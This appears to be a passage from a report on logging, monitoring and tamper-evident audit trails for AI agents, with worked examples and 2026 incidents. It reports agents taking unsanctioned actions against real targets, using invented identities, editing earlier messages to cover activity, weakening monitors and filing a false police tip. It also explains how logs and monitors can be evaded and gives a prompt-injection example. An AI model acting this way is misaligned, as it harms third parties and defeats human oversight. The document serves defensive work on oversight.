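One of these steps is to limit agents to a strict list of permitted network destinations where possible, and to route any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. This makes the network exit a much better capture point, because its log is complete only if no traffic can go around it. Another is to find and restrict channels for "unmonitored model inference", or ways to run a model outside the monitored systems. The agencies also tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, so a firm shouldn't assume an agent will miss an unlogged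 route just because nobody told it about it.

The National Law Review reports that operators should monitor the model, harness, host and network layers, including the agent's reasoning and outputs. Agents must not be able to access or interfere with the monitoring or the logs. The suggested practices also include canaries, which are decoys such as a fake password file that no legitimate task would need. The example firm could place one in each project folder. Canaries need very little review because almost any log entry showing that an agent opened one deserves attention.

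After an incident, operators should have time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs sufficient to reconstruct the agent's steps, tool calls and reasoning traces. They should also preserve records of rejected actions, network logs and logs from the sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs), as far as the investigation requires. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that shutdown policies should cover monitor outages and tampering, and that operators should check that logging works before they restart an agent. These are good rules for any firm, because if agents keep working while their monitors are down, the firm may have to account for hours of activity with hardly any record of it.

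Mitiga's co-founder objects in TechRadar that the list of four layers omits identity, OAuth grants, service principals (identities that cloud platforms give to programs) and API tokens. He argues that deployed agents act through these, and that the resulting records are independent evidence because agents don't write them.

The document does cover identity elsewhere. The agencies list credential management among the established preparations and tell operators to limit agents' access to what their tasks need. ExecutiveGov notes that they also refer readers to a CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens, and TechRadar quotes the later instruction to revoke credentials "under the organization's control". The practices therefore deal with credentials before and after an incident, but the list of layers to monitor leaves out records of how agents use them in between. This omission matters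 because an operator can't revoke the credentials an agent used without knowing which ones they were.

The omission matters more to a company that rents an agent from a vendor than to a laboratory that tests one on its own machines. The laboratory controls all four layers and can learn a great deal from them, while the company may control none. According to TechRadar, the vendor holds the agent's step-by-step record, and the customer has the logs of its identity provider, cloud services, code repositories and data platforms. Those logs are the missing layer, and they may be most of the evidence the customer can get on its own.

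Identity records wouldn't be enough by themselves either. In the upload example, they would show a valid token and a permitted service, but not the password in the archive. They should be added to the other four layers, which are still necessary.

### The UK tests of July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one cyber evaluation 122 times across seven models between 25 and 28 July 2026. According to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*, agents acted against real targets outside the test in 10 of those runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent used invented identities to try to get malicious code into an open-source project, but a human reviewer rejected the code. Help Net Security's *AI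 agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) explains that the researchers had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some of their safety filters, so the agents reached those targets without breaking out of anything.

AISI's security team first detected the incident on 28 July, when it noticed unusual network transfers of data out of its research systems, and contained it within about an hour. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI's monitoring wasn't built to watch the evaluation as it ran. Records of the agents' individual steps could have revealed the problem earlier, but only if a person or program had been checking them at the time.

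Goli presents the one-hour containment as evidence of the value of visibility. That is a little generous, because the hour began when the team discovered the activity, three days after the evaluation started. The alarm also depended on the traffic looking odd because it left through an anonymity network. An ordinary connection to a code-hosting site might not have stood out in a test that allowed internet access. AISI has since called for tighter control of internet access and real-time monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions.

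The case also shows why investigators can't rely only on evidence from the system an agent acted on. Business Standard reports that the agent edited its earlier messages after someone publicly called out its activity. Anyone who looked at the page later would have seen the new wording, but a harness log of the original tool call would still contain the old wording. One agent's invented identities would have looked like several people on the project's site. Other agents later found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so an account name didn't reliably identify a session. AISI would have needed records from inside its own test environment to trace the activity to particular agents and sessions.

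### A missing entry in Copilot's audit log

An audit log can also be incomplete without any interference from an agent. In August 2025, Zack Korman reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, could use a file without leaving the expected audit entry. A firm investigating a leak of that file might have ruled out Copilot because the log showed no sign of it. Investigators couldn't detect the gap from the log alone, because the log would look the same if nobody had opened the file.

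Microsoft supplied both the assistant and the audit log, so a customer would have had few independent records to compare with the log. A customer can still test the log by putting a harmless file in the document store, asking the assistant to summarise it in each of the ways employees normally would, and checking that every request produces an entry. It should repeat the test after software updates, since a vendor may unintentionally change what it logs. CISA's guidance includes a checklist for similar tests, with a question about whether the organisation can detect when its logging has degraded.

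### Checking for actions that nobody logged

A test with known actions covers only the cases that somebody thought to try. A coverage check instead compares records of real traffic from two capture points that should agree. Suppose the example firm's harness recorded 20,000 requests to the tool gateway on Monday, while the gateway recorded 20,150. The difference of 150 is less than 1 percent.

The firm should match the request identifiers before it decides. Suppose 19,900 requests appear in both logs. Then 100 appear only in the harness log and 250 only in the gateway log, which leaves 350 unexplained requests instead of 150. If each log had contained 250 requests missing from the other, the totals would have matched and the firm would not have noticed the discrepancy.

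The 100 requests that appear only in the harness log may have failed before reaching the gateway, or the gateway may have lost some entries. The other 250 are more worrying, because something used the gateway without leaving a record in any logged session. The firm should group them by credential and machine before anyone reads them individually. If 240 came from one engineer's laptop, a single conversation with that engineer could explain nearly all of them. Software can match the logs every night, so the check adds very little to reviewers' work.

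Comparing the two logs cannot reveal an action that is missing from both, so the firm also needs a list of the places where agents run. Four kinds of place are particularly easy to overlook.

Sub-agents may start without the logging that applies to the main agent. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that an outside reviewer from METR, which evaluates AI models, found an error at Anthropic that left calls to sub-agents unreviewed. Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. The article also reports that about 10 percent of the traffic OpenAI meant to monitor from its coding agent, Codex, may have gone unreviewed between May and July. To check for missing sub-agent logs, a firm can match every delegation entry to a session start for the sub-agent and investigate any entry without a match.

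Local set-ups are agents that employees run on their own machines, often with a harness that the security team has never seen. The model provider's usage record can help reveal these agents. The example firm expects about 102,000 model calls a day, so if the provider charges it for 109,000, about 7,000 calls came from outside the logged harnesses. The record won't catch an employee who uses a personal account, but the repository's log or the network exit might.

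When a partner company runs the environment, it controls the machines and probably the host and network logs too. Help Net Security reports that a misconfiguration at Irregular, a firm that ran test environments for Anthropic and OpenAI, let the two companies' models reach the public internet. A contract for such work should give the customer copies of the logs, or at least daily counts of outgoing connections to compare with its own transcripts.

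Agents can also launch workloads that outlast the session, such as a scheduled job or a rented cloud machine. The session's termination entry may list them, but only if the harness detected them starting. The cloud provider's billing record is a better source, because the provider charges for a machine whether or not the harness logged its creation. The firm can investigate any machine that appears on the bill but sends it no host logs.

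## Making alteration of the log detectable

Comparing logs from different capture points is useful only if they still contain what the software originally wrote. Suppose the sub-agent in the coding task did use the password it found and copied 48,000 rows from the customer table. Before anyone investigates, an intruder might delete the log entry for that query to hide the break-in. An administrator might delete it to hide a mistake, such as leaving the password in the configuration file. A faulty program might corrupt it. The agent might remove it to follow a planted instruction or to clear disk space for its tests.

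A firm can make it harder to alter a log, but it can't rule it out. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, accept that it may be impossible to stop tampering by insiders who control the logging system. They argue that the system should at least be tamper-evident, meaning it guarantees that someone can detect the tampering.

### Keeping the agent away from stored entries

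The first protection, which needs no cryptography, is for the harness and the gateway to send each entry to storage on another machine, using a credential that can only add entries. An agent that takes over its own host can still send misleading entries, but it can't change the ones already stored. The credential shouldn't allow reading because the log may contain passwords from other sessions and would show the agent which of its actions the firm records.

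NIST's catalogue of security controls covers this under AU-9, which protects audit information. One optional addition, reproduced in STIGViewer's *Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components*, is to store the records on a physically separate system, so that a compromise of the audited system doesn't also compromise its records. Open Security Architecture lists this addition only in the baseline for high-impact systems. A firm whose agents can run commands should adopt it whatever the system's impact rating, because the agent is already on the machine that produces the records.

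The firm also has to separate the people who run agents from the people who manage the log. Truyo's *AU.L2-3.3.9* quotes NIST's explanation that people with privileged access who are themselves subject to an audit can stop the logging or change the records. At the example firm, engineers who run agents should therefore have no rights over the log store, and log administrators should be unable to launch agents or grant them permissions. An engineer would then need someone else's help to remove an entry.

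According to STIGViewer's *Protection of Audit Information*, AU-9 counts log settings as audit information and requires an alert when someone accesses, changes or deletes that information without authorization. Agents have weakened their own monitors before, so every change to logging, authorized or not, should also alert someone who can't make such changes.

### Hash chains

If an outsider or a dishonest administrator alters the log anyway, hashes can reveal the change. A hash function turns text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing a single character produces a very different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a hash. SHA-256, a common choice for logs, produces 32-byte hashes.

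Storing a hash next to each entry would reveal a disk fault, but a person who edits the entry can simply replace its hash as well. A hash chain makes this harder because each new hash also depends on the one before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ record i)

Here H is the hash function, the two bars mean joining the previous hash to the new record, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on all the records up to that point.

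The table shows a chain of three entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. Someone has edited the middle record so that the query appears to have returned 1 row instead of 48,000.

| Entry | Record | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14, read password file | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:16, query customer table, 48,000 rows (now 1 row) | b05a | 2f93 |
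| 3 | 09:17, session ends | e64d | 91b8 |

A checking program starts at the first entry and recomputes each hash. The first hash matches but the second doesn't, so the program reports a problem at entry 2. If the editor also replaces b05a with 2f93, entry 2 passes and entry 3 fails, because the software originally computed entry 3's hash from b05a. If the editor then replaces e64d with 91b8, the whole chain passes.

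The calculation uses no secret, so anyone who can rewrite the file can repair the chain from the edited entry to the end. At 48 microseconds per entry, a speed measured in a research prototype, recomputing all 406,000 of the example firm's daily entries would take about 20 seconds. The edit would then be detectable only if somebody else had kept a copy of the old final hash, e64d.

A chain can also fail a check when nobody has tampered with it. If a log platform rewrites a time from "09:14Z" to "09:14+00:00", the meaning stays the same but the hash changes. The software should therefore put each entry into one standard form before hashing it, as Sharif's draft requires, and the firm should keep that version even if its search platform uses another. Under the draft, each session starts a new chain, so deleting an entire session breaks no links. A firm that follows the draft needs a second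 chain that lists the sessions.

### Signatures and forward integrity

The logging software adds a digital signature to each hash using a secret private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures but can't create new ones. An outsider who edits entry 2 can still recompute the later hashes but can't create valid signatures for them.

Whoever holds the private key can recompute the chain and sign it again, and the result will pass every check. If the harness signs entries on the agent's own machine, an agent that takes over the machine also gets the key. Sharif's draft recommends that an independent recording component sign entries with a key separate from the agent's. At the example firm, that component could be the gateway or the log store.

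Even a well-placed key may eventually be stolen. Forward integrity, a property that the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined in the 1990s, limits the damage to entries written after the theft. In a simple version, the logging machine shares a secret key, k(1), with a trusted verifier. The machine uses k(1) to compute a tag, which is like a hash that nobody can produce without the key, for the first entry. It then computes the next key by hashing the current one, k(2) = H(k(1)), erases k(1), and repeats the process for every entry.

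If an intruder takes over just before the machine writes entry 500, they will find k(500) and can compute every later key. They can't run the hash function backwards to get k(499), so they can't forge tags for the earlier entries. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that requires little computation and also prevents the intruder from reading those entries.

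In the simple version, the verifier knows k(1) and can therefore compute every key and forge the whole log. This is a problem if the firm and its auditor later disagree about what happened. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography to let an auditor verify the entries without being able to forge them.

Deleting entries from the end is harder to detect. If the intruder removes entries 401 to 499, the remaining 400 still have valid tags. Because the machine has erased k(401), the intruder can't write a convincing replacement for entry 401, and the log has to end at entry 400. A verifier will notice only if it expects more entries. The machine can write a routine entry every minute, even when no agent is running, so that a sudden stop looks suspicious.

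### Merkle trees

A hash chain is inconvenient for verifying a single entry. Suppose a customer wants proof that the firm's log contains the query that exposed their invoice. To connect that entry to the final hash of the chain, the customer would need all the later entries, including those about other customers.

A Merkle tree makes changes to a log detectable by combining the hashes of its records in pairs. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates this with four records. The software hashes each record, hashes the first two hashes together and the last two together, then hashes those two results together. This produces a single hash, the tree head, which changes if any record changes.

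To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the firm supplies the record, the hash of record 4, and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. The customer hashes record 3, combines the result with the hash of record 4, combines that with the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and compares the answer with the tree head. The proof contains two hashes and doesn't include the text of any other record.

The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. With one entry for each of the example firm's 100,000 daily tool calls, a proof needs about 17 hashes (544 bytes), since 2 to the power of 17 is 131,072. With the full 406,000 entries, it needs 19.

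Crosby and Wallach tested a version of this structure on 80 million events. Their prototype used about 3 kilobytes of data to prove that an event was in the log, where an ordinary hash chain might have required 800 megabytes. It can also prove that today's log contains everything in yesterday's log, unchanged and in the same order, without sending the auditor either log. On a single processor core in 2009, it handled 1,750 events per second, while the example firm averages about five per second.

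### Publishing the latest hash

All of these checks compare the log with a final hash or tree head, so somebody other than the operator should have a copy of that value. If the example firm sends its latest hash to an outside auditor every five minutes, the auditor can detect any later change to the entries that hash covers. The auditor receives 288 hashes a day, about 9 kilobytes in total, and learns nothing from them about the agents' work. Entries written since the last hash, about 1,400 on average by the end of each interval, can still be altered without detection.

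Without an outside copy, an operator can remove the last hundred entries and present the rest as the complete log, because a shortened chain is still valid. The operator can also show different versions of the log to different auditors. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors compare the signed hashes they have received, or that the operator publish each hash where everyone sees the same one.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) applies hash chains to records of decisions about a model as well as records of its operation. In one scenario, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and investigators need to know which version of the model was running, which instructions it had, and who approved its release. This information is often scattered across emails and engineering tools. The proposed trail stores approvals,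 exceptions to normal controls and technical changes in one chronological record. If an agent's log did the same, investigators could trace an action to the decision that put the model into service.

Ojewale and colleagues propose three layers, which capture events, store them and let auditors use them. A small open-source library demonstrates the idea by chaining the entries with SHA-256 and reporting the first entry whose hash doesn't match. For stronger protection, they suggest signatures, outside timestamps or a ledger that a neutral party runs. Organisations that don't want to share their raw logs could exchange signed references to particular entries instead.

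Replaying the chain can't by itself confirm that nobody has truncated the log, because removing the final entries leaves no broken link. According to the proposal, replay can also provide this confirmation, but that requires the outside timestamp or ledger, which the design treats as an option for some settings.

### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines several of these methods in a system designed for agents. The recorder writes one event for each tool call, with the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, what ran, what changed, and where the agent's information, code and authority came from. It omits reasoning traces, partly because model providers may prohibit customers from logging them.

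The recorder links the events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree from each batch of events, 100 in the main tests. It then joins the head of each tree, M(t), to the previous batch's result:

R(t) = H(M(t) ‖ R(t−1))

This makes a missing batch detectable. The recorder publishes only R(t), on a blockchain, a public ledger copied across many independent computers so that no single party can easily rewrite it. Publishing a hash this way is called anchoring. The events can stay in encrypted storage elsewhere, each under its own key, so an auditor investigating three events can receive only those three keys.

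In tests with artificial workloads, the full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. The increases are therefore about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, although the abstract presents the full system's figures as the increases. For the example firm's 100,000 daily tool calls, the increases add up to less than three seconds of computing time and 24 megabytes of storage a day. Completing a batch took about 30 milliseconds, mostly to prepare the blockchain transaction, but the agent doesn't have to wait for it.

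Bindschaedler and colleagues then tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions and counted how often each version of the system detected the tampering.

| Type of tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | All of these, with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the order | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
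| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

None of the versions raised a false alarm. The chain scored 90 percent because it detected nine of ten changes and missed the one to the final event, which no later event links to. An attacker who knows this can choose to alter the final event, so 90 percent shouldn't be read as the chance of detecting a real alteration.

The simulated attacker who edited an event also didn't recompute the hashes that followed. An attacker who did would have passed the chain check every time, and could have passed the Merkle check too by replacing the stored trees. The last row is closest to this case, because each of the two versions is consistent by itself and only the anchored copy detected it.

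The recorder also made searching easier, because of its separate fields rather than its cryptography. A text search of the plain log for one policy check returned 79 matches, of which one was correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. The researchers planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, so the difference may be smaller in a real investigation.

### A blockchain or a simpler witness

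The cost of anchoring depends mostly on which blockchain the firm uses. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 costs $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the fees and currency price. At the lower estimate, the example firm would pay about $840 a year. Each batch would cover about 86 seconds of its agents' activity.

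The alternatives include a timestamp authority, which receives a hash and returns a signed statement of the time, and a transparency log, a public record that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. Having an auditor save each hash on arrival is simpler still. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a blockchain works when the parties haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. This could matter if a firm's agent damages a company the firm has never dealt with, because that company may have no reason to trust an auditor the firm chose and paid.

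Even then, anchoring can't force the firm to disclose its records, though it can prevent the firm from changing its version of events later. The blockchain contains only a hash, so the victim still needs the log entry, the Merkle proof and possibly a decryption key, all of which the firm may refuse to provide. The victim also has to find out which blockchain account belongs to the firm's recorder.

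A timestamp authority will stamp the hashes of two conflicting logs without necessarily telling anyone about both, so the firm could later show only the version it prefers. A record of every hash in order, kept by an auditor or on a blockchain, would reveal both logs. The Agent Flight Recorder tests support keeping a copy outside the operator's control, but they didn't include any of these alternatives to a blockchain, so they don't establish that the copy has to be on one.

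For most firms, sending the latest hash to an independent auditor every few minutes is better than publishing it on a blockchain, because it is easier to run and the auditor can raise an alarm if the hashes stop arriving. A blockchain also needs someone to watch for missing hashes, since an operator can delay publishing while it changes recent log entries. Publishing on a blockchain is more attractive for agents that regularly act across many organisations with no common auditor, and a firm can add it later using the same hashes.

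### False, missing and damaged entries

Cryptography protects an entry only after the software has written it. In the earlier upload example, the packing script sent a copy of the archive to the file-sharing service without using the gateway. The gateway's log could have an unbroken hash chain, valid signatures and an anchored tree head, and still contain no record of that copy. Only comparing the log with records from another capture point would reveal the missing entry.

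Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest running the gateway in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it is running. An outsider could then confirm that nobody had altered the gateway's code to skip entries. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but traffic that never reached the gateway could still go unrecorded.

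An entry can also be false from the start. If a compromised harness records that the customer query returned 1 row when it returned 48,000, the chain will preserve the false number. An investigator therefore needs to estimate when an intruder or agent gained control of the recording software. Entries the software had already secured by then are good evidence of what it recorded, but later ones need support from a system outside the intruder's or agent's control. The takeover may have happened well before its first visible sign, so it is safer to assume an earlier time.

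Crosby and Wallach point out that nobody can detect tampering in a log that is never examined. The example firm can have a program verify each day's chain overnight and compare it with the auditor's hashes, which adds almost no work for human reviewers. The log administrators shouldn't control that program, because they could make it falsely report success.

A failed check identifies the first entry that doesn't match, but not who changed it or what it originally contained. To recover the original, the firm needs a second copy of the log under a different administrator's control. Comparing the two copies also helps distinguish accidents from tampering. A block of unreadable characters probably came from a disk fault, whereas a row count that changed from 48,000 to 1 deserves an investigation.

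## Deciding how much detail to keep, for how long, and who may read it

Hashes and outside copies guard against tampering, but the example firm will itself eventually delete most of the log, because storage costs money and a log full of customers' invoices is worth stealing. The firm has to decide how much of each session to keep, when to delete it and who may open it in the meantime.

### Four levels of detail

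Each of the four levels in the table includes everything in the rows above it. The last column applies the levels to the sub-agent that read the database password and copied 48,000 rows from the customer table.

| Level | What the firm keeps | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Times, identifiers, person, agent, model, permission, tool, target, decision, size of the result | When the sub-agent opened the file and queried the database, for whom, and how many rows came back |
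| Tool content | The exact arguments and results of every tool call | Which customers and columns the query covered, and whether a page the agent fetched held a planted instruction |
| Transcript | Instructions, users' messages, model outputs and any reasoning trace | Whether anyone asked for the query, and what the main agent told the sub-agent to do |
| Snapshot | Tool definitions, permission rules, software versions, network settings and project files as they stood at the time | Why the sub-agent could open the file at all, and which other agents run with the same settings |

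Metadata is more useful than its size suggests, provided it includes the target of each action, such as the name of the file an agent read. According to *Audit AI events*, GitLab, a platform where companies store and build software, keeps only details like status, timing, model and tool names for some automated agent jobs, such as scans for flaws in business logic. It keeps no prompts, responses or tool content for these jobs. An investigator could see that a scan called a file-reading tool at 09:14 but probably not which file it read, because the file name is part of what the agent passes to the tool. This may be a reasonable choice for a scanner, whose full transcript could amount to a list of unrepaired flaws, but it would be a poor choice for an agent that can send the file somewhere.

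A false tip to the Philadelphia police shows what more detailed logging adds. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on the department's page about unsolved murders and claimed to have seen someone matching a description. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action by its models.

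Metadata with targets would be enough to find the tip, because a program could list every form an agent submitted to a government address. That list would also have included the 20 incomplete visa applications that an Anthropic agent filed on the State Department's website, according to *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026). But an investigator needs tool content to read the tip and to learn that the model left the name and contact fields empty, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

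Only the instructions explain much about the cause. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. With metadata alone, an investigator might suspect a planted instruction or a disobedient model rather than a gap in the instructions. Thousands of sessions share the same standing instructions, so a firm can store them once and refer to them, and it should do so even for agents whose transcripts it doesn't keep.

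A snapshot is useful when the text of the session doesn't explain what happened. In May 2026, the misconfiguration at the testing firm Irregular that exposed Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to the public internet also affected Google's Gemini, which broke into the systems of three real companies during a hacking exercise. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the exercise involved a fictional company with the same name as a real one, and cites a source who said Irregular and the AI companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. With a copy of the network settings, reviewers can compare how the model interpreted its surroundings, as shown in the transcript, with the actual setup. The copy also helps establish which party configured it.

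### Storage at the example firm

The example firm makes 100,000 tool calls a day. If the metadata for each call takes 1 kB, the firm adds 0.1 GB of logs a day. If the arguments and results bring each record to 20 kB, it adds 2 GB a day. Transcripts seem to need much more space, since saving the whole input of every model call, at an average of 400 kB, takes 40 GB a day.

Nearly all of that is repetition, because each input includes the session's earlier text. Suppose each tool call adds 25 kB of new text (the 20 kB above plus 5 kB of model output and other messages). The input grows until it reaches 500 kB at the twentieth call, after which the harness drops older text to keep it at that size. The average input over 50 calls is about 400 kB, so keeping all 50 complete copies takes 20 MB per session. Keeping only the new text takes 50 × 25 kB, or 1.25 MB. For 2,000 sessions a day, that is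 2.5 GB instead of 40 GB, a saving of about 94 percent.

To avoid storing the same text twice, the harness hashes each piece and uploads it only if the store has no piece with that hash. Each model-call entry can then list the pieces of its input by hash. With an average of 16 pieces per input and 32 bytes per hash, these lists add only 0.05 GB a day. If the harness summarises old text instead of dropping it, it also has to store the summary as a new piece.

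| What the firm stores | Per day | 90 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.1 GB | 9 GB | 37 GB |
| Metadata and tool content | 2 GB | 180 GB | 730 GB |
| Transcripts, new text only | 2.5 GB | 225 GB | 913 GB |
| Transcripts, whole input at every call | 40 GB | 3,600 GB | 14,600 GB |

A full transcript therefore takes only a quarter more space than tool content alone. Snapshots that copy 200 MB of project files for every session would take 400 GB a day, while snapshots that record only the identifiers of the repository version and machine image would take a few hundred bytes per session. Identifiers are enough if the firm keeps those versions and images for as long as it keeps the log, and saves any file that differed from them when the session began.

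At an assumed price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, storing a year's transcripts without repetition costs about $21 a month. Platforms that make logs searchable charge more, often for each gigabyte loaded. At an assumed $2 per gigabyte, loading 2.5 GB of text a day would cost about $1,800 a year, and loading only the metadata would cost $73. At this scale, the price of storage is a weak reason to delete transcripts, and what they contain is a better one.

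### The cost of hashes and redaction

A firm worried about that content could delete the text and keep only its hash, but nobody could then recover the text from the hash. There are far more possible 25 kB texts than 32-byte hashes, and the hash doesn't identify which text the agent read. An investigator can hash an archived copy of a web page and compare the two hashes, but they won't match if even the date at the foot of the page has changed.

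A plain hash gives little protection to a short text such as a customer's phone number, because an attacker can guess it. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a program that hashes a million a second can try them all in less than three hours. The firm can prevent this kind of guessing by using a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key.

Redaction removes or masks the sensitive parts of a text and keeps the rest. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* lists leaving personal data and credentials in agents' reasoning traces as a common logging mistake. It recommends filtering out personal data before the log reaches storage, and calls this "the only reliable place to do it". A filter that looks for typical patterns may still miss a password in a reasoning trace, because the password can appear in an ordinary sentence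 with no field name to mark it.

Redaction also removes evidence. Suppose an attacker plants a sentence in a documentation page instructing AI assistants to email the settings file to the attacker's address. The filter treats the address as personal data and replaces it with "[email]". An investigator can still see the attack but can't search the mail server's log for other messages to that address. If the filter replaces every password with "[password]", the investigator can't tell whether a password in an outgoing message matches the one in the settings file.

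The firm can avoid the second problem by replacing each secret with a consistent label derived from a keyed hash. If a password is labeled "secret-41" and that label appears first in the result of a file read and later in the arguments of an upload, the investigator can trace the password without learning it. The firm should always replace credentials with labels before storing the logs, because an investigator almost never needs the actual password and the firm has to change an exposed password anyway.

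Names, addresses and invoices are harder, because they may be the only evidence of whom an incident affected. AWS's advice would keep them out of the log entirely. Its reasoning is that every later access to a log containing them raises a data-protection concern. That is probably right for an agent that only summarises public documents. But if an agent can copy a customer table and the log left these details out, the firm could not tell customers whether their records were in the copy. For such an agent, it is better to keep the original text where very few people can open it, and to delete it on a fixed date.

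### Open metadata and sealed content

The gateway or harness therefore sends the metadata to a store that security staff can search freely and the text to an encrypted store, with a pointer such as "vault-9f2c" linking the two. Staff can answer most questions from the metadata alone. Anyone who needs the text has to name the session and give a reason, and then gets access to that session for a few hours.

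| Who | Metadata | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Security reviewers | All | One session at a time, with a stated reason |
| Investigators | All | All sessions in the incident, until it closes |
| Engineers | Their own agents' sessions | Ordinary debugging traces, not the sealed copy |
| Log administrators | Maintain the store | Maintain the store but hold no decryption keys |
| Screening software | All | Reads it, but passes on only its flags and short extracts |

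Whenever someone opens the sealed store, the system should log who opened it, which session they read, why, and when. These entries should go to someone outside the group that reads the sessions. A reviewer who opens forty of one colleague's sessions without a case number may be misusing the log, and this outside check is the colleague's only protection against such misuse.

In GitLab, only Owners of a top-level group can view the group's agent sessions. GitLab doesn't store these events until an Owner or a Security Manager turns storage on. Owners can therefore both read the record and control whether it exists, which separate roles should prevent. A firm can reduce the risk by sending the events to its own store as they occur, since GitLab streams them even when storage is off.

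Metadata can also be sensitive. A file name such as "redundancies-march.xlsx" can reveal job cuts to everyone who can search the log. Web addresses sometimes contain access tokens, so the credential filter should also run on the target field.

Split storage also lets a firm delete text on schedule without breaking the hash chain, provided the chain covers only the metadata and a keyed hash of the text. If the chain covers the text directly, every check after a deletion fails. For logs kept for compliance, AWS recommends storage that blocks any change or deletion before a set date. This suits metadata, but a firm that locks full transcripts this way can't remove a customer's data early, even when the law requires it.

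### How late incidents come to light

When to delete the record of a session depends mainly on how long a firm might take to find out that it needs it. Three cases from 2026 show roughly how long that can be.

In June, OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but it found a way to run commands on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails tabled in the Australian parliament. The model accessed the portal at about 4 to 5 am on 19 June, eastern Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, during a review of earlier runs. The team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September.

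EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June, 84 days before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. That was the date in the United States. It was already 19 June in Australia, so the gap by Australian dates was 83 days. OpenAI documented the access about 54 days after it happened and first told someone in Australia 29 days later.

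Delays in detection and notification have different causes. A company has to monitor its agents better or search its logs sooner to shorten the delay in detection. The delay in notification begins once the company has the evidence, and it depends on lawyers, managers and finding the right person to contact. OpenAI sent its email to an address meant for tips from the public. According to Information Age, Services Australia's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

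In the Philadelphia case, most of the delay came before Anthropic found the tip. It did so on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police had received the tip the day it was sent, but their system marked it as spam, so they had no reason to look at it.

Google's case adds a third delay, between private notice and public disclosure. Irregular says that it told the AI companies in late July, roughly two to three months after the break-ins. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that Google publicly confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, the last of four companies to disclose the same fault at Irregular. Google also says that it contacted the three companies that were broken into, but it gave no date, so they may not have waited the full four months from May to September to find out. *Google Confirms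 Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Google's reason for not making an announcement was that its safety checks had worked as intended.

| Case | Action | Company found out | Affected party told | Detection | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | About 54 days | About 29 days |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days |
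| Gemini break-ins | May | Late July, from Irregular | No public date | Two to three months | Unknown |

On 9 October, US officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties, as Ghaffary reports. That may shorten the time before those parties are notified, but it can't help with an incident that a company hasn't found.

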